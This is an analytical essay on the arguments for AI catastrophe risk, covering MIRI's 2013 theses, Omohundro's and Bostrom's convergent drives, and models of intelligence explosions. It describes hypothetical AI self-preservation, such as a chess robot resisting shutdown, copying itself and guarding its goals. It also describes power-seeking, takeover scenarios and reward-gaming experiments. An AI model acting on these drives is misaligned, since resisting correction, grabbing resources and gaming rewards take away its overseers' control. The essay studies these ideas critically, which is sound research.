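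The report's version of the complexity thesis already contains part of the fragility thesis. In it, Yudkowsky writes that an AI needs complex information in its utility function to bring about good outcomes, and that no short principle will do. This rules out simply telling the AI to make people happy, but it leaves open whether a 10,000-page description of human values that omits privacy would be good enough. Only the fragility thesis implies that such an omission could ruin almost everything.

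Goertzel had objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and the post's thesis about complexity mentions only an AI with random goals. The fifth thesis, fragility, extends the argument to competent teams. It is the only claim on the list about people who tried to give an AI good goals and nearly succeeded. It also has the least evidence behind it, mainly the comparison with a telephone number and the thought experiment about boredom.

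The two texts also reach different conclusions. In the report, Yudkowsky concludes that a great deal depends on solving two problems before the first intelligence explosion: keeping an AI's goals stable and giving it human values. In the post, he predicts that good-sounding goals "will lead to a bad outcome". The report's conclusion is much easier to defend. Solving the two problems would be enormously valuable even if leaving them unsolved led to extinction in only one case out of ten, but the post's prediction would then be wrong in the other nine.

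### Why almost any goal is possible

In the report, Yudkowsky argues for orthogonality by describing how to build an agent. Suppose a program can answer the factual question of how many paperclips will exist if someone takes a given action. It predicts that buying a steel mill would lead to ten million paperclips and that endowing a hospital would lead to none. If an engineer connects the program to a machine that carries out whichever action has the highest predicted number, the combination is an agent that seeks paperclips. The better the program predicts, the more powerful the agent becomes. If the engineer has the program predict the number of cured patients instead, the same system would endow the hospital.

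Such an agent would protect its goal because it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them, which is the reason Muehlhauser had given Wang. Yudkowsky argues that, by the same reasoning, an AI that starts with good goals would have no reason to discard them for simpler ones.

This recipe is in some tension with what Yudkowsky had written about tools. The program that predicts paperclips has no goals of its own, so it is close to Karnofsky's tool AI, and the engineer turns it into an agent much as Tallinn's master program would. The recipe doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky, because orthogonality requires only that the combination is possible. But anyone persuaded by the recipe has some reason to think that people could build the predictor without the machine that acts.

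Bostrom, who named the thesis, defines intelligence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. This definition helps him answer the objection that a very intelligent being would discover moral truths and act on them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagines a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be a flawless planner. An AI might likewise be unable to appreciate moral truths and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

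The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. It uses general intelligence to show that an AI could escape human control, but Bostrom's narrower sense to show that the AI could have any goal. Häggström, who had made the case for AI risk in earlier work, replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). The objection succeeds only if an AI must be able to question its own goals to outwit people. Critics who believe this need to explain why excellent prediction and planning would not be enough.

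Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, wrote the longest defence, *General Purpose Intelligence*. In a note on a draft, he said the paper would succeed if it forced people who expect an intelligent AI to be moral to argue for that view rather than assume it. The version published in 2013 concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An AI that wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and one whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down will hardly function. Armstrong therefore defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any goal that is simple enough to use and does not refer to their own intelligence.

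Armstrong argues for the orthogonality thesis mainly by working out what someone who denies it has to believe. If no superintelligence could have the goal of making paperclips, a society that badly wanted to build such a machine would fail even if it spent a million years on the problem. Nobody could build an oracle either, because a less intelligent machine that wanted paperclips could ask it what to do. He also quotes a commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

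Some goals might still not last in some environments. Bostrom himself points out that an AI might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others inspect its code, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) presents counterexamples that depend on the environment. They refute only the strong version of the thesis, that almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment. The weak version, that they can be combined in at least one environment, is enough for the Institute's post.

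### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) develops the argument for convergent goals using the example of a robot built to win chess games. The robot cannot win games if it is switched off, so it will try to stop people from switching it off. More computers would help it play, so it will try to break into other machines and copy itself. It will also try to keep its goal from being changed. Omohundro compares it to a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

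He allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that might give itself a desire for revenge, even though taking revenge would use up resources, and show it to potential attackers to deter them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the paper behind the talk, he calls these tendencies drives and expects them in any sufficiently advanced AI unless something explicitly counteracts them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), which appeared about ten weeks before the Institute's post, restates the point about resources.

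Bostrom lists five things that most agents would have reason to seek: survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He qualifies them more carefully than Omohundro does. For example, an agent with reliable advisers may not need to be intelligent itself, and the larva of the sea squirt digests part of its brain once it has found a rock to live on. An AI that arrives after its rivals have claimed everything may be unable to expand.

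Bostrom says the reasons are strongest for a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can expand using few resources. Even a modest goal might not stop it from expanding. An AI asked for 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check that there were 32. It could go on checking forever, because another check would always have a little value for its goal and nothing else would have more. Bostrom also warns against relying on an AI that cooperates because cooperation is useful to it. An AI whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi might work peacefully with people until it expected to calculate more digits without them.

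The thesis about convergent goals therefore depends partly on the one about the intelligence explosion. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches a similar view by formal analysis. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little about an agent whose goals are unknown, because the agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they bring. For example, a printing press gives more power than a ship to someone who wants to persuade people, but less to someone who wants to trade. Tarsney finds the claim more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because that agent wouldn't have to choose between the two.

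### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky lists his theses without arranging them into an argument. To get from them to the Institute's fear of a catastrophe, a reader needs something like this:

1. Someone will build an AI able to start an intelligence explosion. (Not on the list)
2. The AI will soon be too capable for people to correct. (Intelligence explosion)
3. It will be an agent that pursues goals in the world. (Not on the list)
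4. It could have almost any goals, and greater intelligence will not improve them. (Orthogonality)
5. With most goals, it will take resources that people need and resist attempts to change it. (Convergent instrumental goals)
6. Goals that people would endorse have no short description. (Complexity)
7. Goals that are nearly right lose almost all the value. (Fragility)
8. So a list of good-sounding goals will end badly. (Indirect normativity)
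9. So a Friendly AI takes much more work than the crudest AI able to start an explosion. (Large bounded extra difficulty)
10. Without a special effort, nobody will do that work in time. (One of the post's strategic implications)
11. So without a special effort, the first intelligence explosion will be a catastrophe.

The lemmas draw on the theses in different ways.

| Thesis | Does indirect normativity need it? | Does the extra difficulty need it? |
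|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes, or people could correct a bad list as they went along | Yes, because self-improvement might begin in a crude AI |
| Orthogonality | Yes, or the AI would arrive at better goals by itself | Yes, because it makes Friendly AI possible |
| Convergent instrumental goals | Not strictly, since turning up everyone's pleasure centres is harmful in itself | Only to explain why a capable AI would protect its own goals |
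| Complexity | Yes, or a short list might be enough | Yes for choosing the goals, but not for keeping them stable |
| Fragility | Yes, or a long but imperfect list might be enough | Yes, or small errors would do little damage |

The step to indirect normativity also leaves out the option of an AI that acquires habits from examples, as language models do. Yudkowsky compares an AI that follows its programmers' list with one that works out what people would want on reflection. Learning from examples may turn out as badly as following a list, but the theses don't show that it will.

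### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) highlights the words "could be" in Bostrom's account of how people might program a superintelligence, and Bostrom says in a footnote that what is logically possible may not be easy in practice. Armstrong goes further. He expects a particular team to build the first AIs with particular goals in mind, and thinks their methods will probably aim at a narrow set of possible goals. He says that for such a team, the thesis is mainly a warning not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

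It is a useful warning, but it doesn't establish how often the team will miss its target. Bostrom tries to address part of this by claiming that an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. This is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand, but much less plausible for a language model, because it learns from text full of human concerns and nobody knows how to train one to have only that goal.

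Experiments with simpler systems offer better evidence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an AI trained to open chests with keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another system was supposed to water tomatoes, but its reward depended on how few dry ones it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Both systems had learned something close to what their makers wanted but failed badly at the actual task.

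Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that AIs will often have slightly wrong goals, but denies that such cases come anywhere near an AI that would sacrifice humanity. He also expects systems with broad training to make fewer of these mistakes. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said it would not, on moral grounds.

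The illustration is weak, because what a model says in a conversation is a poor guide to what it would do with real power. Betley and colleagues also made the same model, GPT-4o, hostile. But Thorstad is right that the tomato example doesn't establish the Institute's conclusion. An AI with slightly wrong goals threatens everyone only if small errors have enormous consequences. The fragility thesis is that they do, and the experiments don't test it.

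### What "most goals" means

According to the thesis about convergent goals, most possible utility functions favour gathering resources. There are infinitely many such functions, so "most" has no meaning without a measure, a rule for how much each one counts, and the post does not give one. In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a way to make such comparisons. Thorstad explains and criticises their proposal.

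In a simplified version, a robot can switch itself off or enter one of two rooms, and its choice is permanent. The three outcomes are worth three points, two points and one point, but nobody knows which is worth what. Being switched off is best in two of the six ways to assign the points, and one of the rooms is best in the other four. With 99 rooms, being switched off is best in only 1% of the assignments. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that keeping more options open tends to be better under most ways of shuffling the rewards. They conjecture that an AI choosing the best actions would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

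Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose the engineers replace the off switch with a "Dreamland" of 200 harmless states, in each of which the robot counts a different number of sheep. The same method now implies that the robot will prefer Dreamland to the 99 rooms about 67% of the time. If that is correct, the engineers have an easy way to make the robot harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible robot would treat all 200 states as much the same, the engineers can't learn much about the off switch by counting outcomes either.

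He also doubts that an AI could easily have had the shuffled goals. A man who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would be a robber if the numbers were swapped, but that doesn't mean he came close to becoming one. His upbringing aimed to give him the values he has, just as an AI's training aims at particular goals rather than a shuffled version of them.

Neither objection affects the simpler point that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips will need metal. But that argument starts from a known goal, and the thesis was attractive because it seemed to allow predictions about AIs whose goals nobody knows.

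Thorstad also separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve most goals.
- Agents will therefore seek power.
- They will seek so much that they permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Yudkowsky had already noted in the post that an AI can have a final preference against doing any particular thing, so one that loved people would not want to break them apart for their atoms. So both men agree that an AI with enough concern for people would be safe. They disagree about how hard it is to produce one, and the convergence thesis doesn't settle that.

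### Agents, dates and the amount of extra work

Omohundro's 2008 talk comes closest to arguing for the missing premise that an advanced AI will pursue goals. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting petrol. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to find such inconsistencies in its own preferences and remove them if doing so doesn't take too many resources. It would then act as if it were maximising a utility function.

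Bostrom sees less pressure toward consistency. An agent that rarely meets anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies, or that refuses to bet, loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of fixing them. Karnofsky's complaint about Omohundro's definition of AI also applies here, because the argument might explain how an inconsistent agent becomes consistent but not why a tool would become an agent.

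*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), published by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University site, makes a related objection using a chess program. The program's goal has meaning only within the positions and moves it searches. A faster computer would let it search further ahead in the game, but the search would never include the plug in the wall. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro's robot can also predict what happens in the room. His argument applies only to machines that can make such predictions and whose goals depend on what happens there.

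Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, later debated how well real systems would fit this picture. They discuss "consequentialism", meaning choosing actions for their expected results. Ngo agrees that an AI with a great deal of it would be very dangerous, but thinks that real systems are messy in ways that make the idea fit them less well. Yudkowsky answers that a good abstraction still applies in a messy world, with some messiness around it. The coding agents of the 2020s settle only part of this question, because they plan and act to finish a task for a user, which is much less than pursuing a lasting goal against everyone's wishes.

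The theses also give no date for the first dangerous AI, so someone could accept all five and expect it in three hundred years. The argument can still be valid without a date, but the date affects how much anyone should do about the risk now. Muehlhauser and Salamon had discussed the date in their paper, but the post leaves it out.

Yudkowsky also doesn't estimate the extra difficulty of Friendliness. He calls it "large" and "bounded", but "bounded" means only that the work is finite, and "large" could cover almost anything. Suppose a careless team needs ten years to build a self-improving AI. A careful team with a four-year lead can still finish first if a Friendly one takes thirteen years, but no realistic lead will be enough if it takes a hundred.

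How much work an AI's makers must do to keep its goals stable depends on how capable it has to be before it can start an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky believes that a sufficiently intelligent AI will preserve its own goals when it rewrites itself. If only an AI of that kind can start an explosion, its makers can leave much of the work on stability to the AI, and their main task is to give it the right goals. If a crude program that changes itself at random can start one, they also have to make its goals stable. The theses don't cover which case is more likely.

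### How the Institute changed its list

Two years later the Institute published another list. MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) consists of these premises:

1. People have a general ability to solve problems in many different fields.
2. AI systems could become much more intelligent than people.
3. If people create highly intelligent AI, its decisions will shape the future.
4. Such an AI won't be beneficial by default.

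A rapid intelligence explosion is no longer a premise. An AI might gain a decisive advantage by improving its own software, but also by inventing new technology, copying itself or manipulating people. The 2015 list calls the claim about shaping the future the most uncertain of the four. An AI that collects stamps would probably start by earning money to buy them, and would stop trading with people only if it could get more by taking what it wanted.

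Complexity and fragility are missing too. The last claim keeps the main point of orthogonality, that an AI may understand what people intended without acting on it. A version of convergence appears in an example of an AI that kidnaps people for cancer research and resists attempts to alter it because they would slow it down. The list also adds a rough date for human-level AI, which the Institute expected within a century, barring catastrophe. The Institute still assumed that the AI would be an agent, which it described as a system that predicts outcomes and acts to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

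The 2015 list is better suited to critics because it gives opposing views and a short reply to each. One reply, that computers do exactly what people program them to do, has dated badly. It is true of the arithmetic inside a language model but misleading about the model's behaviour. For example, GPT-4o became hostile after training on insecure code, although nobody programmed it to do so.

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote a longer and much gloomier list of reasons to expect disaster. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises some of its premises in *On AGI Ruin*. One is that a powerful unsafe AI would kill everyone quickly, so there would be no second chance. Another is that within two years of the first group becoming able to build such an AI, five more groups could do the same. A third is that safety methods that work on weak systems would fail on powerful ones. This third premise, if true, defeats Karnofsky's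 proposal to learn from experiments, and the 2013 list has no equivalent.

In 2025 the Institute finally stated the missing premise about agents on a web page titled "The Problem". The page claims that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals and very likely to pursue the wrong ones. The orthogonality thesis had claimed only that this could happen. The proposed remedy also changed. In 2013 Yudkowsky wanted a careful project to build a Friendly AI first. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the Institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

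The stronger claims need stronger evidence, and some sympathetic readers did not find enough. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that the forecaster Peter Wildeford considered the book's central claims overconfident, although he thought the world needed more of its paranoia. Critics also still had trouble identifying which argument to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that "there is no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites people who worry about AI. Goertzel had asked for a clear argument in 2010, and by 2025 the Institute had published several with different premises.

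## How did "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" frame the question of runaway self-improvement?

Yudkowsky's 2013 report is entirely about the first of the five theses, that an AI can use each gain in ability to help make the next. Good wrote in 1965 that machines cleverer than any person would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky treated this as a question of how large successive improvements would be, because the process runs away only if later improvements don't shrink too fast.

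He called this process cognitive reinvestment: using the output of thinking to get more or better thinking, by buying computing power, speeding up computers or improving algorithms. Chalmers had stated one version of the condition in 2012 as his "proportionality thesis", which holds that if a designer becomes more intelligent by some amount, the systems it can design become more intelligent by the same amount. But hardly anyone had tried to model the process. In 1998 Hanson had modelled an economy staffed by software copies of human brains and predicted that it would double in size within months. His copies were no cleverer than the people they came from, so his model didn't cover what happens when cleverer designers take over.

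Yudkowsky used the word "microeconomics" because an AI, like a firm, would choose among investments. One investment might multiply the AI's resources by 100 in a year, and another by 1.001 in an hour. If the AI could keep reinvesting the hourly gain, it would have more than 6,300 times its original resources by the end of the year. He therefore expected a self-improving AI to rewrite its software long before it built a chip factory.

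Yudkowsky declined to start from a strict definition of intelligence. He compared this to asking why fire is hot, which people can do by pointing to the bright stuff coming off the sticks, without a correct theory of combustion. He thought strict definitions had misled some critics. One of them, Mahoney, had defined self-improvement as a rise in the Kolmogorov complexity of an isolated program, which can be shown to grow only very slowly. Yudkowsky answered that a program can invent powerful technology without improving in that sense.

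### The Chicago reactor

Yudkowsky explained his question by comparison with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. If k is 0.9, one neutron leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, and the total over all generations is ten. If k is 1.1, each generation is larger than the last and the total has no limit.

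Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the reactor six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron count climbed and then levelled off. In the afternoon, Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later, after 14 doublings, or a rise of about 16,000 times.

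All this happened with a k of only 1.0006. At that rate, the neutron count takes about 1,156 generations to double, so the doubling time depends on how long a generation lasts. Fragments of the split atoms released about 0.6% of the neutrons late, which slowed the reaction's growth. Without these late neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the "prompt" neutrons, which come out at once, had given a k of 1.0006 by themselves, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

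Yudkowsky did not argue that AI must behave like uranium. Uranium bricks don't push the control rod back out, whereas an AI with a reason to grow might work around whatever slowed it down. Fermi also understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would start the reaction, and nobody can make a similar calculation for AI. Yudkowsky hoped only to find out which of three cases was closest to the truth.

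| Case | Why someone might expect it | What might follow |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzle: k below 1 | The easy discoveries run out, and each further gain takes far more work | Engineers can build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of them achieve little more than one, and people are cheaper to employ |
| Combustion: k slightly above 1 | Clever people have reinvested their discoveries for decades, and the world economy has grown at a roughly steady rate | AIs gradually speed up growth until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year |
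| Explosion: k well above 1, with short generations | People could never reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, but an AI could | An AI rewrites its code, buys or steals server time, and emails DNA sequences to laboratories whose proteins it uses to build molecular factories |

Yudkowsky expected the explosion. He attributed the combustion case to Hanson, noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.

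He also warned that the three cases combine several separate quantities into one. In the reactor's terms, an AI that doubled its ability once every ten years would have a k of 2, while one that improved by 1% a day would have a k of only 1.01 but would double every ten weeks. People could probably cope with the first but not the second, so telling a combustion from an explosion requires knowing how long each round takes as well as k.

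### Two calculations

Yudkowsky illustrates the fizzle with logarithms, which grow very slowly. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, and that of a million is only about 13.8. Suppose an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gets back the logarithm of that work. It adds the gain to its 1,000 units and tries again:

- log(1,000) ≈ 6.908
- log(1,000 + 6.908) ≈ 6.915
- log(1,000 + 6.915) ≈ 6.915

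The second round adds about 0.007 to the return and the third adds less than 0.00001, so growth has stopped for all practical purposes.

The AI ends up barely better than it started, partly because the formula adds the gain to the work. If the gain multiplied the starting work instead, a return of 6.908 would let the AI do 6,908 units in the next round. Growth would still stop, but at about 9,118 units, roughly nine times the starting level. Self-improvement could therefore stall and still leave behind a much more capable machine.

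The scale used to measure returns also affects whether they look logarithmic. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess ratings, which are logarithms of a player's strength. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Someone who argues that exponentially more computing brings only linear gains has to explain why her scale is the right one.

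The other calculation makes self-improvement look unstoppable. Suppose that computing speed doubles every 18 months while people do the research, and then the researchers become programs that run on the computers. Their first doubling takes 18 months. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on. All the doublings together take 18 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 36 months, after which computers are infinitely fast. In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published a version in which the first doubling takes two years, as Ord recounts.

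Yudkowsky also gives the calculation as a differential equation. Let *s* be the amount of time the researchers have experienced, and let computing speed be e^*s*. If they experience time at the speed of their computers, then

d*s*/d*t* = e^*s*, which gives *s* = −log(*c* − *t*).

Speed is then 1/(*c* − *t*), which becomes infinite when the calendar time *t* reaches *c*. With a doubling every 18 months of experienced time, this happens after about 26 months. This is sooner than 36 months because the researchers benefit from every small gain at once instead of waiting for a full doubling.

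Yudkowsky does not accept either version as a forecast. Physical limits would eventually stop the growth, and he doubts that the curve would keep even roughly this shape until then. Researchers would also have to wait for the outside world, since the tenth doubling would leave them about a day to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. He concludes only that if people thinking at a constant speed can sustain Moore's law, researchers who keep getting faster should beat it. He argues that anyone who denies this has to suppose that chips suddenly become much harder to improve just as AIs take over the work.

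That conclusion is too hasty because, as Yudkowsky himself notes, Intel sustained Moore's law by spending exponentially more researcher-hours on each generation of chips. If each doubling takes more research than the last, some of the AIs' extra speed only makes up for the extra work. The outcome then depends on how quickly the required research increases.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Outcome |
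|---|---|---|
| The same | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | Infinite speed after 36 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | Infinite speed after 72 months |
| Twice as much | 18, 18, 18, 18 | Moore's law continues unchanged |
| 2.5 times as much | 18, 22.5, 28.1, 35.2 | Progress slows down |

Progress would slow down, even without a sudden change when AIs take over the research, if each improvement took more than twice as much work as the last. Yudkowsky would have to show from the historical record that this doesn't happen.

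### Whether old trends still apply

Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil about a chart showing Moore's law continuing at its usual pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going, and seemed to suggest that the work would get harder at the same rate as the machines got better at it, which is the case in the third row of the table. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. Minds that ran a million times as fast as people would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he found it absurd to expect them to take another year and a half to develop their next computers.

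He based his objection on an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. In the 1970s, by Yudkowsky's account, the Federal Reserve tried to lower unemployment by tolerating more inflation. Employers and workers came to expect higher inflation, and the old relation shifted. Lucas concluded in 1976 that a trend is a poor guide once someone changes the conditions that produced it. Prediction then requires a model of the underlying causes, which economists call microfoundations.

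Hanson preferred the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar cases. Psychologists have found that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture this year's shopping in detail. In a 2008 blog post, Hanson compared a future leap in machine intelligence with four earlier jumps in growth, which followed the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he estimated that the next jump would take a few years at most and leave an economy that doubled every week to a month. He distrusted detailed stories about how it would happen because it is "way too easy" to invent new theories, and he wanted people to test such theories first on things they know well.

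The Lucas critique works well against Kurzweil's chart but less well against Hanson, who was not extending the current trend. He looked at past times when the old trend broke, and assumed only that the next break would resemble them. The world economy was doubling about every fifteen years, so even a doubling every month would be 180 times as fast.

Yudkowsky had other objections that apply more directly to Hanson:

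- People who take the outside view pick different comparison classes. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose jumps in growth, and one online commenter chose beliefs that a new world is coming, which have never come true.
- The method works when the new case is very similar to the old ones, as one Christmas is to another. AI may differ from farming far more than farming differed from industry.
- Hanson's range for the new doubling time was too narrow for anyone to know. Yudkowsky admitted that this objection sounds suspiciously like "I don't know, so you can't know either".

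The two men also disagreed about how an AI would use its computing power. In Hanson's model economy, it ran more copies of human minds. Yudkowsky thought that faster or larger minds would bring better returns, and that better-designed minds would bring the best. He argued that ten people working for ten years can usually achieve more than a hundred people working for one, and that no number of chimpanzees can do a person's intellectual work. He concluded that Hanson's estimates had to be too low.

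Yudkowsky printed Hanson's reply to a draft in a footnote. Hanson said that leaving those factors out of a formal model did not mean he thought them negligible, and that modellers can hardly avoid leaving out important things. Yudkowsky agreed, but answered that this omission predictably biased the result in one direction.

Hanson's reply is correct but incomplete. The answer to it is also correct if everything he omitted would speed up growth, but some of those factors might slow it down, such as experiments that a faster mind still has to wait for. The Lucas critique gives a reason to expect the old curve to bend, but only a model of the causes can show which way. Yudkowsky conceded that his own model made only vague predictions, and that models with many hidden causes are hard to fit to a small amount of data.

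### What the report leaves out

Yudkowsky asks how fast an AI could improve if it tried to improve as fast as possible and met only the obstacles that already exist. People would still have firewalls on their computers, for example, but no worldwide agency would be hunting for self-improving programs. He excludes monitoring to avoid an argument that goes in circles. A sceptic says that an intelligence explosion is not a concern because a monitoring agency would stop it. If someone doubts this, the sceptic replies that an explosion is impossible anyway, so neither claim is properly examined.

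Yudkowsky also left out what the AI wants, except in the short list of theses. He thought a very competent team could, with difficulty, design an AI that chose to improve slowly, but would have no reason to do so unless the AI could otherwise improve faster than its programmers could check its work. He therefore wanted to know the maximum speed first. He did not consider a high speed bad news in itself, because he thought it would make the outcome depend more on what people did beforehand.

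This is a sensible way to divide up the problem, but the answer would be an upper limit, not a forecast, and would not include a date. Yudkowsky and Shulman were still trying to explain why their median estimates for the arrival of an intelligence explosion were 45 years apart. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated how much computing power would match a human brain. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, several years earlier than he had predicted, but no human-level AI appeared.

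### Three steps toward a formal model

Yudkowsky wanted researchers to replace arguments like his own with explicit mathematics, and proposed that they do so in three steps:

1. Take one person's position at a time and write it as equations that relate what goes into research to what comes out. State which historical facts the person thinks rule out which equations, and what else she is assuming.
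2. Build a common set of equations from which anyone can assemble all these positions. Add a table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and which facts seem to count against them.
3. Choose a range of equations wide enough to contain something like the truth, and give the simpler ones more weight. Adjust the weights to fit history and calculate the probability of an explosion. Then change parts of the model to see how much the answer moves.

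Under the first step, for instance, someone who expects logarithmic returns would have to write down the logarithm and explain how it fits the gap between chimpanzees and people. Yudkowsky expected even the third step to answer only a few questions, mostly with a yes or a no.

He completed none of the steps. The three cases and the two calculations cover only some of the first step, and in the long middle part of the report he defends his own position in words, drawing on evolution and computer chess. He called the rest an open problem and estimated that solving it would take at least a doctoral thesis, and perhaps a funded team. The Institute set up a private mailing list for qualified researchers who wanted to work on it.

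Yudkowsky nevertheless believed that history rules out most regular growth curves that would not produce an explosion. Until somebody writes down the curves and checks them, critics can share or reject this judgement but cannot test it. He acknowledged his own bias, writing that if a trustworthy-looking model predicted no explosion, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it, though he would try not to hold it to a higher standard than a model that agreed with him.

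### Later models

Economists later did much of the mathematical work, mostly by adapting their models of growth. Ord writes the simplest version as

Ȧ = *c*A^*r*

where A is the AI's ability, Ȧ is the speed at which it rises, and *c* is a constant. If *r* is 1, ability grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. If *r* is less than 1, growth is slower than that, and if it is more than 1, ability becomes infinite within a finite time. So *r* does a job similar to that of k, except that a k above 1 in the reactor meant only exponential growth.

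In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what happens once AIs can do all the research. They conclude that the feedback might overcome the growing difficulty of new discoveries. In a sequel, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one.

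Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from an equation that economists have used since the 1990s:

Ȧ = δR^λ A^(1−β)

R is the amount of research and δ sets the overall scale. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as much research. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises.

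Tadepalli keeps the number of people and computers fixed, so R can grow only if the AIs improve. They can become more efficient, which means doing more research with the same computers on tasks they can already do, or more capable, which means doing a larger share of the tasks. Suppose AIs do 90 of a laboratory's 100 kinds of task. If they become a million times more efficient but can't learn the other ten, the laboratory soon spends nearly all its time waiting for people to finish those ten. If they learn all 100 but become no more efficient, the same computers have to do more work.

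Tadepalli defines a return for each kind of improvement. The return for efficiency is the number of times the supply of AI research labour doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The return for capability is the same measure applied to the ceiling set by the remaining human work. An explosion happens only if both returns are greater than 1, which is the case in 49% of his simulations.

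Tadepalli separates the two because the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this as implausible as Yudkowsky found the idea of replacing a person with chimpanzees. Ord has a similar complaint about models in which AIs only become more efficient. He says that these models describe a "labour explosion", and that somebody still has to model an intelligence explosion.

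Other recent work is even closer to the reactor analogy. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with how fast research gets harder. Rapid progress isn't necessarily self-amplifying, and progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it speed up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines how much a one-unit gain in a model's capabilities adds to the next generation's, which is close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

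Some of the new models include obstacles that Yudkowsky left out of his calculation about computing speed. AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an intelligence explosion dies out if extra thinking can't substitute for those experiments. They estimate from data whether it can, and get opposite answers from two versions of their model.

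Ord concentrates on the length of each round, which he calls the generation time. He proves that ability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the rounds shrink towards zero, however large the gain from each one. The sequence of 18, 9 and 4.5 months meets this condition, but he thinks real research is very unlikely to. Yudkowsky's warning did not depend on ability becoming infinite, however. If no doubling could take less than a month, the rounds would last 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 and 1.125 months, and one month each after that. Computers would never become infinitely fast, but after four years they would be about 262,000 times as fast as at the start, compared with about six times under the old trend.

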